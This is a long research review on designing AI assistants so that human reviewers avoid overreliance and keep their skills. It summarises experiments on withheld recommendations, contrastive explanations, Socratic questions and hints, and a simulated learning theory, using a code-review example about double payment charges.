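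People can also learn from an AI that recommends an answer, if its explanation addresses the mistake they were about to make. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, had participants choose the best of seven forms of exercise for fictional people. One was Natalie, a 62-year-old who wanted more muscle and flexibility and liked indoor group activities. An ordinary explanation listed the reasons pilates suited her. A contrastive explanation identified resistance training as the choice many people would make, then explained that it might build muscle better but that pilates did more for flexibility.

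The researchers predicted the likely mistake with a model of how laypeople choose, which they built using answers from people who had worked without help. Another model, based on a kinesiology expert's choices, supplied the right answers. The analysis covered 628 people, who answered five questions alone, 14 with their assigned form of help, and then five more alone. The AI was right on about 71 percent of the middle 14 questions.

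On the last five questions, adjusted for how well people had started, those who had seen the AI contrast its choice with the likely mistake got 47 percent right. Those who had seen ordinary explanations got 39 percent, and those who had never had AI got 32 percent. People who had seen the AI contrast its choice with a random alternative got 41 percent. The difference between 47 and 41 percent was only marginally significant, so the evidence that the assistant has to predict the particular mistake is weak.

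One group chose an exercise first and then read the AI's reasons for recommending its choice over theirs. They later scored 43 percent, significantly better than people without AI but not significantly different from those given ordinary explanations. Deciding first may therefore help people learn when the reply addresses their own answer, but this experiment can't show that deciding first caused the higher score, and the group that scored best saw the AI's recommendation immediately.

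The contrasts did not reduce overreliance. When the AI was wrong, people followed it 58 percent of the time with either ordinary explanations or contrasts with a likely mistake, and 59 percent of the time when they had decided first. Across all the AI groups, people got 14 percent of those questions right, compared with 29 percent for people without AI. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that an argument about someone's own choice is especially persuasive, which may have cancelled out the benefit of deciding first.

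The experiment also made the AI's errors hard to catch. When the AI was wrong, it recommended the most popular wrong answer and contrasted it with the next most popular one, so people were comparing two wrong answers. Something similar could happen with the payment change. If the assistant has spotted the double charge, it can explain that many reviewers would approve the retries because they run only after a timeout, but that the first payment may have gone through. If it has missed the double charge, it might raise the concern that retries could overload the provider and explain why they won't. The reviewer would then feel that the assistant had dealt with the objections.

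As in the nutrition experiments, participants took the final test immediately afterwards. They were laypeople with plenty to learn about exercise, and a senior reviewer may gain much less.

### Evidence without a verdict

Leaving out the recommendation helps less if the explanation gives only the reasons for the AI's preferred answer. If the assistant mentions only the timeout and the passing tests, everything it mentions supports "safe", even though it hasn't said so.

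Miller (2023) makes this criticism in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* by comparing two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you what to do and then why, while Prudence asks what you have in mind and gives you the evidence for and against it. Miller thinks most forcing designs are still like Bluster, except that they pause before giving an opinion. Miller proposes systems that narrow down the options and then show evidence for and against the ones the person wants to examine.

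The proposal is based on research showing that experts often start with a quick intuition and then test it, so a system that tries to suppress intuition could waste their expertise. In a study of trainee anaesthetists that Miller cites, the best decisions came from those who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Those who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. Miller accepts that people may ignore evidence, and that weighing it takes more effort than reading a recommendation. The approach is meant for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, which might include changes to payment code but not all 200 changes in a week.

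*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea with 302 people who judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. A statistical model was wrong about six of the 12 houses. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence behind it, a second saw only that evidence, and a third saw evidence for and against all three prices but no prediction.

| What people saw | Agreed with the model when it was wrong | Disagreed when it was right |
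|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 74% | 18% |
| Evidence for the prediction only, prediction hidden | 54% | 41% |
| Evidence for and against every price | 53% | 24% |

Hiding the prediction reduced agreement with the model's mistakes by about 20 points in both groups. But people shown one-sided evidence also missed many of the model's correct answers. They often ignored the evidence, presumably because they couldn't tell which price it supported. In the nutrition experiments, the explanation was much more clearly linked to the answer, which may be why withholding the recommendation worked well there.

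People who saw both sides were best at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones. Their d′, calculated roughly from the averages, was about 0.6, compared with 0.3 for those who saw the prediction and 0.1 for those who saw only its evidence. The people who saw both sides took no longer than the other groups.

But evidence can be as misleading as a verdict. The evidence for one expensive house pointed strongly to a medium price. In a smaller follow-up where participants explained their reasoning, everyone who saw evidence for all three prices wrongly chose "medium" for that house.

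In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people each fact-check eight claims with an AI that gave a verdict, a certainty score and, in two of the three groups, a written explanation. Participants could also click to open two source documents. They said they had used the evidence in 68 percent of their decisions, more than anything else on the screen. In the group without a written explanation, 83 percent opened all the documents, compared with 55 and 57 percent in the other two.

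People relied on the AI's verdict 73 percent of the time when it was right and 36 percent of the time when it was wrong. Warren and colleagues attribute this to the easy access to evidence, but every participant had that access, so the experiment can't show what difference it made. Everyone also saw the AI's verdict. An early pilot accidentally came closer to Miller's proposal. Participants were asked whether claims were true, with no time limit, and they often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers then added a five-minute limit and changed the question to whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research.

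Neither the house-price experiment nor the fact-checking one tested people later without the AI. Trattner's study of health claims did so after a week and found no advantage for the group that saw evidence first. That group eventually saw a verdict too, so the result doesn't rule out that people learn when they never see one. But it makes it risky to assume that people learn whenever they see evidence first.

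### Which designs do both?

| Design | Less overreliance with the AI present? | Better unaided performance later? |
|---|---|---|
| Answer on request, or after a wait | Yes, on meals | Not tested |
| Own decision, then the AI's answer | Yes on meals, no on heart sounds | No better than right-or-wrong feedback |
| Partial explanation | Yes, but less than a full explanation | Not tested |
| Explanation without a recommendation | Yes on house prices, but people missed more right answers | Yes on nutrition, minutes later |
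| Recommendation contrasted with a likely mistake | No | Yes on exercise, minutes later |
| Evidence for and against each option | Yes, on house prices | Not tested |

None of these experiments found a design that reduced people's overreliance and also taught them. Withholding the recommendation is the most promising, because it achieved each in a separate experiment. But the tasks were different, and the people who learned never encountered a wrong AI. A convincing experiment would use an assistant that is sometimes wrong, and would test people without it weeks later on faults they had not practised finding.

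Until then, a company could reasonably treat its reviewers differently. The senior reviewer already knows how payments fail, so she mainly needs to commit to a verdict before seeing the assistant's, and to have a test that settles disagreements. The junior reviewer could do the same all year and still not learn about lost replies. She needs the assistant to tell her about them or lead her there with questions, and then she has to work out for herself what they mean for the code.

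## Assistants that ask questions instead of answering

A questioning assistant could lead the junior reviewer to the double charge without telling her about it. How much she has to work out depends on the question, which could nearly state the fault or be general enough to fit any piece of code. More specific questions also require the assistant to know more about the fault, which matters for oversight because a supervisor most needs to catch the errors that the assistant has missed.

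### Four kinds of question

| What the question does | Example on the payment change | What the assistant must know |
|---|---|---|
| Turns an explanation into a question | "If the provider didn't reply in time, does it follow that the customer hasn't paid?" | Which step of the reasoning is weak |
| Probes the person's reasoning (Socratic) | "What are you assuming about the provider when you call this safe?" | Very little |
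| Hints at the answer | "How do the other payment functions label a charge before sending it?" | The fault, or what correct code looks like |
| Challenges a conclusion already reached | "You've approved this. What is the best reason to reject it?" | Only the reviewer's verdict |

An assistant that has found the double charge can ask any of these questions, but it could also just report the error. If it has missed the charge, it can still question the reviewer's reasoning or challenge her approval. Such questions help only if she knows enough to answer them well.

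In *Questions*, Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2025) adapt a classroom list of Socratic questions for people who make decisions using a machine's recommendations. The original list covers the purpose of a decision, the information and assumptions behind it, its consequences, and how it looks from another point of view. The researchers expect such questions to reduce overreliance, but the paper only proposes a way to write them and does not test them.

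### Clarifying questions can make people check less

Many chatbots already ask questions before they answer, mostly to find out what the user wants. Before writing payment code, an agent might ask whether to retry a failed payment twice or five times. The answer gives the agent information it lacks but doesn't make anyone examine the code.

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, tested how clarifying questions affect checking. They gave 180 people everyday tasks such as choosing a smart lock, each with three firm requirements. Half the participants first answered two questions about their preferences, which the assistant's plan then followed. Two of the three plans each person saw broke a requirement. For example, someone who wanted to install the lock themselves got a suitable lock, but it would arrive a week after the deadline.

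People who had answered questions spent 55 seconds reading a plan, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They accepted 52 percent of the faulty plans unchanged, compared with 39 percent. But they also accepted more of the sound plans, 76 percent compared with 61. If a request for changes counts as a rejection, d′ was about 0.7 with the questions and 0.6 without them, so the questions mainly moved the threshold. (The estimate is rough, because some people asked for changes as a matter of taste.)

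People who had answered questions were more likely to miss a fault in the parts of the plan that the questions had covered. They accepted 60 percent of plans with a fault there, compared with 43 percent of plans with a fault elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people consider a matter settled once they have answered a question about it and can see their answer in the plan. People may also read less critically when a plan suits them, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Either way, a reviewer who asked for two retries and then sees two in the code may feel that she has dealt with the retries.

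### Turning the explanation into a question

The best-known experiment on questions that prompt reasoning is by Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*. They had 204 people judge whether statements about divisive social issues were logically valid. (The project page, MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, gives the number as 210.) They compared giving people no feedback, an explanation of the AI's assessment, and a question that conveyed the relevant information.

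Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a page of design guidance, reproduces one of the items. The statement is that government action can't bring about equality of opportunity, since Britain repealed a 2010 equality bill. The AI then asks whether the failure of one bill means other government actions would fail too.

People recognised flawed statements more accurately with the questions than with the explanations or with no feedback. According to the project page, the questions also made them want to check the information against other sources, though this doesn't mean that they did.

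Putting the point as a question seems to help in itself, even if anyone who reads the question can tell that the expected answer is no. The explanations also came from an AI that was always right, and they helped less. Perhaps people who have to answer a question apply the point to the statement instead of just reading it.

The result still falls well short of showing that questions help supervisors. The AI always had correct information about which statements were flawed, so its questions never misled anyone. The improvement was on flawed statements, so it may partly be because people became more willing to call any statement flawed. The questions also addressed only the logic, so a person could correctly answer the one about the equality bill without finding out whether Britain had really repealed it.

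Danry and colleagues measured how well people judged statements while the questions were in front of them. A reviewer might catch the double charge because the assistant asks whether a customer could already have paid, then miss the same fault a month later without that question.

### Hints that stop short of the answer

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested people after taking the assistant away. Their randomised experiment included nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey, in maths sessions that covered about 15 percent of the curriculum in three grades. In the first part of each session, students practised on problems with their notes and textbook. One group also had a GPT-4 chatbot that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, a second had a GPT-4 tutor that gave hints but held back the solution, and a third had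 no AI. In the second part, everyone took an exam without any help.

| Compared with students who had no AI | Practice grades | Exam grades, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Hint-giving tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference |

The percentages are relative to the grades of the students without AI. If those students had averaged 30 out of 100 in practice and 60 in the exam (invented figures), the chatbot group would have averaged 44 in practice and 50 in the exam, and the tutor group 68 and about 60.

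Students who used the ordinary chatbot often asked for solutions and copied them, and they didn't notice they were learning less. Students who used the tutor more often asked for help or tried an answer themselves. Judging by practice grades alone, both tools seemed to be working.

The tutor removed most or all of the harm, but it didn't make students better at maths than their classmates without AI. In an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues report no positive effect on the exam, which students took without the tutor, even though the tutor group's practice grades were more than double those of their classmates without AI. That is disappointing for a school, but an employer who plans to use AI anyway would be glad to find that staff learned as much as they would have without it.

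It is hard to say how much of this came from withholding the answer, because teachers had helped to design the tutor's instructions and so the quality of its help also differed from the chatbot's. The tutor's students did much better in practice than the chatbot's students, which suggests that quality mattered. If the tutor had merely withheld correct answers, its students should have done worse than students who could copy them. GPT-4 on its own may have made mistakes that students copied. Today's models rarely get school maths wrong, so the gap in practice grades would probably be smaller now. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to test a tutor that gave hints without teachers' input and a chatbot that gave full solutions with teachers' input.

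*ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, by Pardos and Bhandari (2024), suggests that a person doesn't have to write the hints. In their experiment, 274 people worked on algebra or statistics with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors, or no hints. The two groups with hints didn't differ significantly in how much they learned, but only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without hints. The experiment compared ChatGPT's hints with human tutors' hints, so it can't show what teachers contributed to the tutor in Turkey.

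Evidence from outside experiments also suggests that students learn less when ordinary chatbots are freely available. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten years of records from ALEKS, an online maths platform. It compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which are much harder to paste. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27 percent relative to graph problems. In supervised tests, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25 percent relative to graph problems. With that drop, a student who would otherwise get 70 percent right would get about 64 percent.

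The fall in the odds has a wide margin of error, from 2 to 44 percent. The records don't show who used a chatbot, and they include no comparison with a questioning tutor. They make the harm from the ordinary chatbot more believable but add no evidence about the remedy.

Another problem with applying the Turkish result to code review is that nobody knows the right answer for the payment change in advance. A tutor can steer a student towards the answer to a school maths problem because somebody already knows it. For training, a company could get around this by giving junior reviewers old changes with known faults and having the assistant offer hints on those. During live review, an assistant can hint only at faults it has already found.

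### Socratic questioning in class and in conversation

An assistant can ask questions that probe a person's reasoning without knowing the answer itself. In *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?*, Gousopoulos (2026) tested this kind of questioning with 270 secondary-school students who had to decide how a community should respond to climate change. A third of the students investigated the problem with an AI that asked Socratic questions, pressed for evidence and refused to make the decision. Another third did the same investigation with help from a teacher and printed questions matched as closely as possible to the AI's. The rest had ordinary lessons on the same material.

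Before and after, each student filled in worksheets that covered seven steps of making a decision, from defining the problem to monitoring the results. Scores could range from 7 to 28. The AI group gained 6.0 points, the group with printed questions 4.6, and the group with ordinary lessons 2.6. The difference between the AI group and the printed-questions group was moderately large (d = 0.69).

This is the best result for questioning so far, because the AI group did better than students who had similar questions without AI. The AI could respond to what each student had written, which a sheet of paper can't do. But it also raised arguments and points of view that the student had missed, so it supplied some of the ideas itself.

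Gousopoulos assigned whole classes to each condition, and 90 students make up only a few classes, so one good teacher could have shifted a group's average. The second test came soon after the lessons. No group had an AI that simply gave answers, so the experiment can't show that questioning is better than answering.

The AI's advantage over printed questions was also smallest on the steps most like reviewing. It was 0.13 standard deviations for comparing options against criteria and 0.15 for collecting and analysing data, compared with 0.52 for planning how to monitor the results. Students seem to have learned to make fuller plans, but they may not have become better at finding flaws in someone else's plan.

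The month-long study of news judgements by Rani and colleagues is closer to reviewing, because people had to tell real items from fakes. The chatbot was meant to persuade, but it also asked questions in many conversations. Rani and colleagues used a language model to classify the chatbot's behaviour, then checked how that behaviour correlated with people's accuracy on fake news. Guiding questions were associated with slightly lower accuracy during the conversation (a correlation of −0.18) and higher accuracy on new items afterwards (0.29).

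One would expect this if questions slow people down but teach them something. However, guiding questions had an even stronger link (0.46) with how well people judged items before discussing them with the chatbot. Rani and colleagues take this as a sign that people learned from the questions over the month, but the chatbot may instead have asked more questions of people who were already good at spotting fakes. The link with later accuracy was also only just significant (p = 0.047), and with so many strategies tested, one or two such results could easily be due to chance.

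MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* quotes Danry, who also worked on this study, as saying that AIs that "ask" are better at getting people to learn than AIs that "tell". The study doesn't establish this, because everyone used the same persuasive chatbot. The paper leaves a comparison between questioning and direct answers to future research.

Challenging people worked less well in the same data. When the chatbot played devil's advocate, people judged fakes much less accurately during the conversation (−0.56), though this happened in only about six of the 48 cases analysed. Asking people how confident they were was associated with lower accuracy afterwards (−0.42). People who have correctly spotted a fake may take "How sure are you?" as a sign that they are wrong, just as the doctors who judged heart sounds gave up correct answers when the AI disagreed. Fischer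 and colleagues (2025) cite older research in which a devil's advocate improved the decisions of human groups. A chatbot's user may not realise that it is playing a part, as people in a group would, and may think it has found a real mistake.

### What experienced clinicians thought of the questions

Experts may have less to learn from a good question than students and lay participants do. In *Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions*, Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2026) added questions to a copy of a system that clinicians already use to choose treatments for chronic low back pain. The system predicts how likely each treatment is to work. One question asked whether a 47-year-old patient's age was relevant, since the warning threshold is 50. Another asked whether the patient's expectation of recovery could change from "no" to "yes", which would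 raise the predicted effectiveness of surgery from 23 to 46 percent.

Six spine clinicians who tried the prototype said in interviews that they generally didn't think the questions would help them reflect. They already considered some of the points routinely, such as earlier operations, and thought others, such as the patient's age, were less important. But they could imagine using the questions as reminders at the end of a long day, or to show beginners how the system works. For example, the system lowers its prediction for anyone who has had surgery before, although an operation 20 years ago may hardly matter.

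Fischer and colleagues concluded from the interviews that a good question fits the case, raises something the clinician wouldn't consider anyway, and has an answer the clinician can find and act on. It also has to come at the right moment and not ask too much. By that standard, "Have the tests passed?" is useless to the senior reviewer. "Does anything else in the project already prevent repeat charges?" is much better, because it sends her to the tagging function, which she might not have opened.

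We know from six interviews what clinicians think of the questions, but not whether the questions improve their decisions. Opinions are unreliable evidence here, since the students in Turkey didn't notice that the chatbot was harming their learning. A busy expert who claims never to forget a routine check could also be wrong.

No known trial has given some working professionals an assistant that asks questions and others one that gives answers, then tested weeks later how well they judge new work without the assistant. This comparison matters most for human oversight.

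### How questions go wrong

A generic question such as "Have you considered the edge cases?" fits all 200 of the week's changes. The assistant can ask it even when it has missed a fault, but the reviewer will probably stop reading it within a day or two. Making the question specific to the change is harder. Fischer and colleagues had a language model write questions from the back-pain system's predictions, and a few mentioned things that weren't in the patient data, such as haemoglobin levels. A similar error in code review could make a reviewer waste ten minutes on a question about a function that doesn't exist.

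A specific question can also lead someone to repeat the assistant's mistake. Suppose the assistant has missed the double charge and asks, "Could five retries overload the provider?" The reviewer finds that they could, cuts the number to two and approves the change. She has fixed a real problem, but some customers will still be charged twice. She may be more confident in the change than if the assistant had said "Safe to merge", because she reached the conclusion herself.

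Experiments on political opinion show that an AI's questions can change what people conclude. *Beyond argumentation* reports two experiments with 5,000 participants in which an AI asked people to give arguments for their views on contentious American policies. In the first experiment, this made extreme positions on gun regulation more moderate. A reviewer needs to know that an assistant can influence her in this way without stating an opinion. The experiments on flawed statements can't show how often people would follow a misleading question, because the AI in them was always right.

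People can also answer carelessly, as some doctors may have done with the SLOW checklist. This is especially easy when a yes-or-no question has an obvious answer. It is harder with a question like "How many charges does the provider receive if its first reply gets lost?", because the person answering has to trace the code or run a test to find the number.

But somebody then has to check her answer. If she writes "one" and the assistant has made the same mistake, it will tell her she is right, and the question will have reinforced her error. A test of the lost-reply case would show whether she is right without relying on either of them. Microsoft warns in its guidance that measures against overreliance can backfire, and recommends testing them with the system's actual users.

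### Do questioning designs preserve the skill?

The third premise of the case for questioning assistants is only partly supported. The best evidence for it is the Turkish experiment, in which students who got hints did about as well on their own as students who had practised without AI, while students who could get full answers did worse. For beginners, an assistant that withholds the answer can therefore avoid harm that an ordinary chatbot causes. This is a reason to take the idea behind commercial study modes seriously. However, the experiment took place in one school, the exam followed soon after practice, and students solved problems rather than judging other people's solutions.

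The evidence that questions make people better than they would be without AI is much weaker. It rests mainly on Gousopoulos's classes, where teachers or other differences between the groups could explain part of the gain. Danry and colleagues found that people judged better while the questions were present, but this doesn't show whether the improvement lasted.

It is also unclear whether people learn because of the questions themselves. People tend to remember what they have had to work out, but they might work out just as much if the assistant stayed silent for a few minutes. None of these experiments included a group that simply had to wait. An assistant may not even need to withhold its answer, since people in the exercise experiment by Buçinca and colleagues learned from immediate recommendations that addressed their likely mistake.

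Nobody has tested whether being asked questions preserves experts' skills. A senior reviewer who has to open the tagging function to answer a question will plausibly remember how it works. But she would get the same practice by reviewing that change without an assistant, and nobody has shown that the question adds anything. A company has fair reason to give its junior reviewers hints instead of finished answers on training cases, but it has no comparable evidence that a year of questions would preserve its senior reviewers' skills.

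## When answering a question teaches and when it does not

Long before chatbots, psychologists compared what people learn by answering questions with what they learn by reading the answers. People usually learn more by answering, but beginners often learn more when someone shows them what to do, which matters for the junior reviewer.

### Practice that looks good and teaches little

*Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) reviews decades of this research. It distinguishes performance, which is how well people do during practice or right after it, from learning, which is change that lasts and carries over to new situations. Practice that improves one can harm the other.

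In one experiment, people read short passages on topics such as sea otters. Some then reread the passage, while others tried to recall it without getting feedback or seeing it again. Those who reread it remembered more on a test five minutes later. But when the test came after two days or a week, those who had tried to recall the passage remembered more, even though they had recalled only about 70 percent of it. Retrieving something from memory makes it easier to retrieve later, which is known as the testing effect.

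People also remember a word better if they produce it themselves, for example by completing "hot–???", than if they read the pair "hot–cold". This generation effect can occur even when the guess is wrong. People who see "whale" and have to guess the word paired with it almost never guess "mammal". Once they see the answer, though, they remember it better than people who only read the pair. A reviewer who guesses wrong about the danger of a retry may benefit too, if someone then tells her the answer.

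Help during practice can hide how little people are learning. In a 1968 study, people learned to track a target with a joystick, some while another person physically guided them. The guided group did better during training, but six weeks later they did worse than those who had practiced without guidance and no better than people who had only watched.

Learners are poor judges of what teaches them. In one survey, 93 percent of students thought cramming taught them more than spreading out their study. In another, 84 percent listed rereading among their main study methods, and only 11 percent mentioned testing themselves. A reviewer's feeling that she learned a lot from a clear explanation is therefore weak evidence that she did. Her results at work may be weak evidence too. Trattner cites an experiment in which management consultants did data-science tasks better with GPT-4, but afterwards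 knew no more than consultants who had used ordinary online resources.

### When being shown works better

A junior reviewer who has never heard of lost replies has nothing to retrieve, and she may not know enough to work out the danger. She might learn more from a worked example, which shows a problem and its full solution step by step. According to educational psychologist John Sweller's cognitive load theory, people can hold only a few unfamiliar things in mind at once. A beginner who has to search for a solution therefore has little capacity left for learning how it works.

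In *The Worked Example Effect, the Generation Effect, and Element Interactivity* (2015), Chen, Kalyuga and Sweller tested when students learn more from being shown an answer and when they learn more from producing it themselves. In the first experiment, 33 ten-year-olds in China studied geometry formulas, then either wrote them out from memory or studied them again. Those who wrote them out remembered more (d = 0.96). Later that day, the children practised finding the area of shapes made up of two simpler ones. Those who studied two worked examples and solved two problems did better on the test than those who solved all four problems themselves (d = 0.65). Children can memorise a formula one symbol at a time, but by the researchers' count, the area problem has about 20 connected elements for a beginner.

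The second experiment used similar tasks with 36 thirteen-year-olds who had covered the material a year earlier. They did better on both tasks when they had to produce the answers themselves. The researchers estimated that the area problem involved only about three elements for these students, because they already knew how to find the area of each part. The groups were small, and the tests came within minutes of practice. Nobody measured how much mental effort the children needed, so the results support the pattern better than the explanation for it.

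The change from one experiment to the other is an example of the expertise reversal effect, in which help that benefits beginners holds back people who know more. *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (Kalyuga, 2007) reviews several studies that followed the same people as they improved. In one, trainees learning to write equations for electrical relay circuits at first did 0.69 standard deviations better with worked examples than with exploration. After more training, they did 0.33 standard deviations better with exploration. Kalyuga argues that people who already know the steps waste effort comparing the explanation with what they know.

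Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* describes a meta-analysis by Tetzlaff and colleagues that combined 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. People with little prior knowledge learned more with a lot of support than with a little, by about half a standard deviation. People with more prior knowledge learned more with less support, and the difference was nearly as large.

*The worked example and expertise reversal effect in less structured tasks* (2013) notes that this evidence comes mostly from highly structured tasks. Code review is not highly structured. The "experts" in Kalyuga's training studies also had only a few weeks of practice on a narrow kind of problem. A reviewer with fifteen years' experience may react differently, though she is unlikely to need more explanation than they did.

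### What to ask a new reviewer and an experienced one

The junior reviewer should probably start by studying complete reviews of old changes. One review could show how a payment can go through before the timeout, where the new code bypasses the tagging function, and how to confirm the fault with a test. She could then explain each step in her own words, which *Exploring the Design and Impact of Interactive Worked Examples* (2026) describes as a way to move from studying examples to solving problems. Later reviews could leave out the last step, then the last two, until she does the whole review herself. Kalyuga's review includes a study of circuit analysis in which beginners learned more from a slow transition from examples to problems, and more advanced students learned more from a fast one.

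Questions can be part of this from the start if each one is small enough to answer. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) compared novices who received only explanations with others who had a Socratic tutor to help them correct their errors. The researchers expected the tutor to waste time. Its users did take longer, but they were less frustrated and did better on the skills they had practised, though not on related skills. The paper suggests that beginners benefit more from the way a tutor breaks up the problem than from the explanation of an error. An assistant might first ask the junior reviewer what the provider does when a request arrives, then what happens if its reply gets lost.

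Explaining lost replies to the senior reviewer wastes her time, while having to recall the danger herself should make it easier to recall next time. But expertise, as Kalyuga uses the word, is fluency in a specific class of tasks, so even a preschool child can be an expert at folding paper. A senior reviewer of payment code may be a beginner in a programming language she has never used. The assistant should therefore adjust its help to how well she has handled similar faults, not to her job title. The expertise reversal studies measured how people learn, so they don't show that asking her questions would preserve a skill she already has.

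### Questions that people can't answer by copying

A question teaches little if the person can answer it by repeating what the assistant just said. This idea is central to Trattner's Verification Learning Theory, published in October 2026. The theory links how reliable an assistant seems, how likely people are to check its verdict, and how much they remember afterwards. Trattner has simulated it on a computer, but nobody has tested it on people yet.

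His main example is the claim that a sports drink improves the performance of adults who don't exercise regularly. The only evidence is a trial in trained athletes, and the drink may work differently in people who don't train, so the right response is to withhold judgement. An assistant correctly reports that the evidence is insufficient.

If the task is to say whether the evidence supports the claim, a person can copy the assistant's verdict and be right without reading about the trial. Trattner calls such a task copyable. A check-requiring task is one that people can't answer by copying the verdict, even when the verdict is right. For example, the person might have to choose which of these changes to the trial would alter the right response:

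- The participants were adults who don't exercise regularly.
- The participants were younger trained athletes.
- The trial lasted ten weeks instead of eight.
- The researchers measured performance by cycling instead of running.

Only the first change matters, and "insufficient evidence" doesn't show that. To work that out, the person has to compare the people in the trial with the people in the claim. Trattner calls this comparison a check, and it counts as one even if the person gets the answer wrong.

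A code reviewer who is asked "Is this change safe?" can copy the assistant's answer. If she is asked "In which of these cases would the customer pay twice?", with options that include a declined card, a request that never arrived and a reply that got lost, she has to check the change to work out which case causes the double charge, even if the assistant has correctly said "Not safe to merge". But if the assistant has also explained the double charge, she can copy that too.

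### From trust to memory

The first part of the theory describes how people judge an assistant's reliability. They start from what someone has told them and revise it as they see more verdicts:

perceived reliability = (κρ₀ + m) / (κ + n)

Here ρ₀ (rho) is the reliability they were told to expect, and κ (kappa) is the weight they give that figure, measured in verdicts. They have seen n verdicts, of which m turned out to be right.

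Suppose a user hears that the assistant is right 80 percent of the time and gives that figure as much weight as 10 verdicts she has seen herself. She then sees 20 verdicts, all correct. Her perceived reliability is (10 × 0.8 + 20) / (10 + 20) = 28/30, or about 93 percent. If 4 of the 20 are wrong, it stays at (8 + 16) / 30, or 80 percent. The warning fades when her experience doesn't confirm it, and it fades faster if she gave it little weight. If κ is 2 instead of 10, the same 20 correct verdicts raise her estimate to 98 percent.

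The second part concerns checking:

chance of a check = T + (1 − T) × h

T is 1 if the task requires a check and 0 if the person can copy the assistant's answer. If the person can copy the answer, the chance that they check it is h, which rises with their confidence in their own judgement and falls as the assistant seems more reliable and as checking takes more effort. If the task requires a check, the chance is 1 whatever they think of the assistant, as long as they answer in earnest.

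After each claim, a source other than the assistant gives the right answer and names the rule behind it. In the sports-drink case, the rule is that a finding may not hold for people unlike those in the study. In the theory, a person who has checked the claim gains one full memory trace for that rule, while a person who has only read the explanation gains a fraction of a trace, ε (epsilon).

The table works through these steps using the midpoints of the ranges in Trattner's simulation, including an ε of 0.15. The ranges are assumptions, not estimates from data.

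| Perceived reliability | Chance of a check | Average trace per claim |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, copyable task | 12% | 0.25 |
| 93%, copyable task | 24% | 0.35 |
| 80%, copyable task | 62% | 0.68 |
| Any, check-requiring task | 100% | 1 |

The traces then fade. The strength of a rule in memory at any later time is:

strength = ln(e^β + sum of w × t^−d over all traces)

For each trace, w is its weight (1 or ε), t is the time since the person formed it, and d is how fast it fades. β is the strength of the rule before any practice. A trace fades faster if the rule was already strong when the person formed it, so ten checks in one afternoon add less lasting strength than ten checks spread over several weeks. The stronger the rule, the more likely the person is to recognise later that it applies to a new claim and to respond correctly.

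### Why a more accurate assistant may teach less

People who know an assistant is always right have little reason to check its verdicts, so they get little practice. As a result, a more accurate assistant may teach people less about judging for themselves, even when a correct explanation follows every verdict. Trattner calls this the accuracy paradox.

He simulated this with 1,000 sets of assumptions. In each, simulated people practised on 24 claims over three weekly sessions and judged new claims without the assistant 90 days later. The gains below are medians, in percentage points of accuracy. Accuracy is averaged over claims that people should accept, reject or leave undecided.

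| Assistant and task during practice | Claims checked | Later gain over the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Always right, copyable | 16% | – |
| Said to make errors but never does, copyable | 40% | 2.4 |
| Makes errors as stated, copyable | 57% | 3.6 |
| Any of these assistants, check-requiring | 100% | 5.8 |

Trattner acknowledges that the order of the rows follows from the assumptions, so the simulation is not evidence that people learn this way. The sizes of the effects depend heavily on numbers that nobody has measured. In the middle 80 percent of the simulations, the gain from a task that requires checking ranged from 1.3 to 13.9 points.

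Even if the theory is right, a company shouldn't choose a worse assistant to train its staff. The last row is the same for all three assistants because trust has no effect when a task requires a check. The company could use the most accurate assistant and occasionally ask staff a question that the assistant's verdict doesn't answer.

When ε is high, people learn nearly as much from reading a good explanation as from checking, so checking adds little. In the simulation, raising ε to 0.6 reduced the gain from tasks that require checking to 1.0 point, and raising it to 0.9 nearly eliminated the gain. Trattner admits that a low ε is least plausible for novices, who learn well from worked examples. His theory therefore applies better to reviewers who know how to look for lost replies but seldom do than to those who have never heard of them.

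### Assumptions and rival explanations

The strict version of the theory makes three assumptions. The first is that people answer questions that require a check in earnest, however much they trust the assistant. The second is that a check teaches them the same amount whether they made it out of doubt or because the task required it. The third is that reading an explanation without making a check teaches them equally little, whatever the task or the assistant. Trattner considers the second the riskiest. He bases that assumption on older experiments in which people who processed words in the same way remembered about as many of them whether or not they were trying to learn.

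The closest rival to Trattner's theory is that doubt also makes people check more thoroughly or read the explanation more carefully. To compare the two, researchers could give everyone a task that requires checking and tell only some of them that the assistant makes errors. Trattner's theory predicts that both groups will learn the same amount, while the rival predicts that the doubters will learn more. But the difference could be tiny. When Trattner doubled what simulated doubters learned from each claim, they ended up only 0.9 points ahead. An experiment would need about 530 people per group to rule out a difference of 2 points, and about 2,100 per group to rule out a difference of 1 point.

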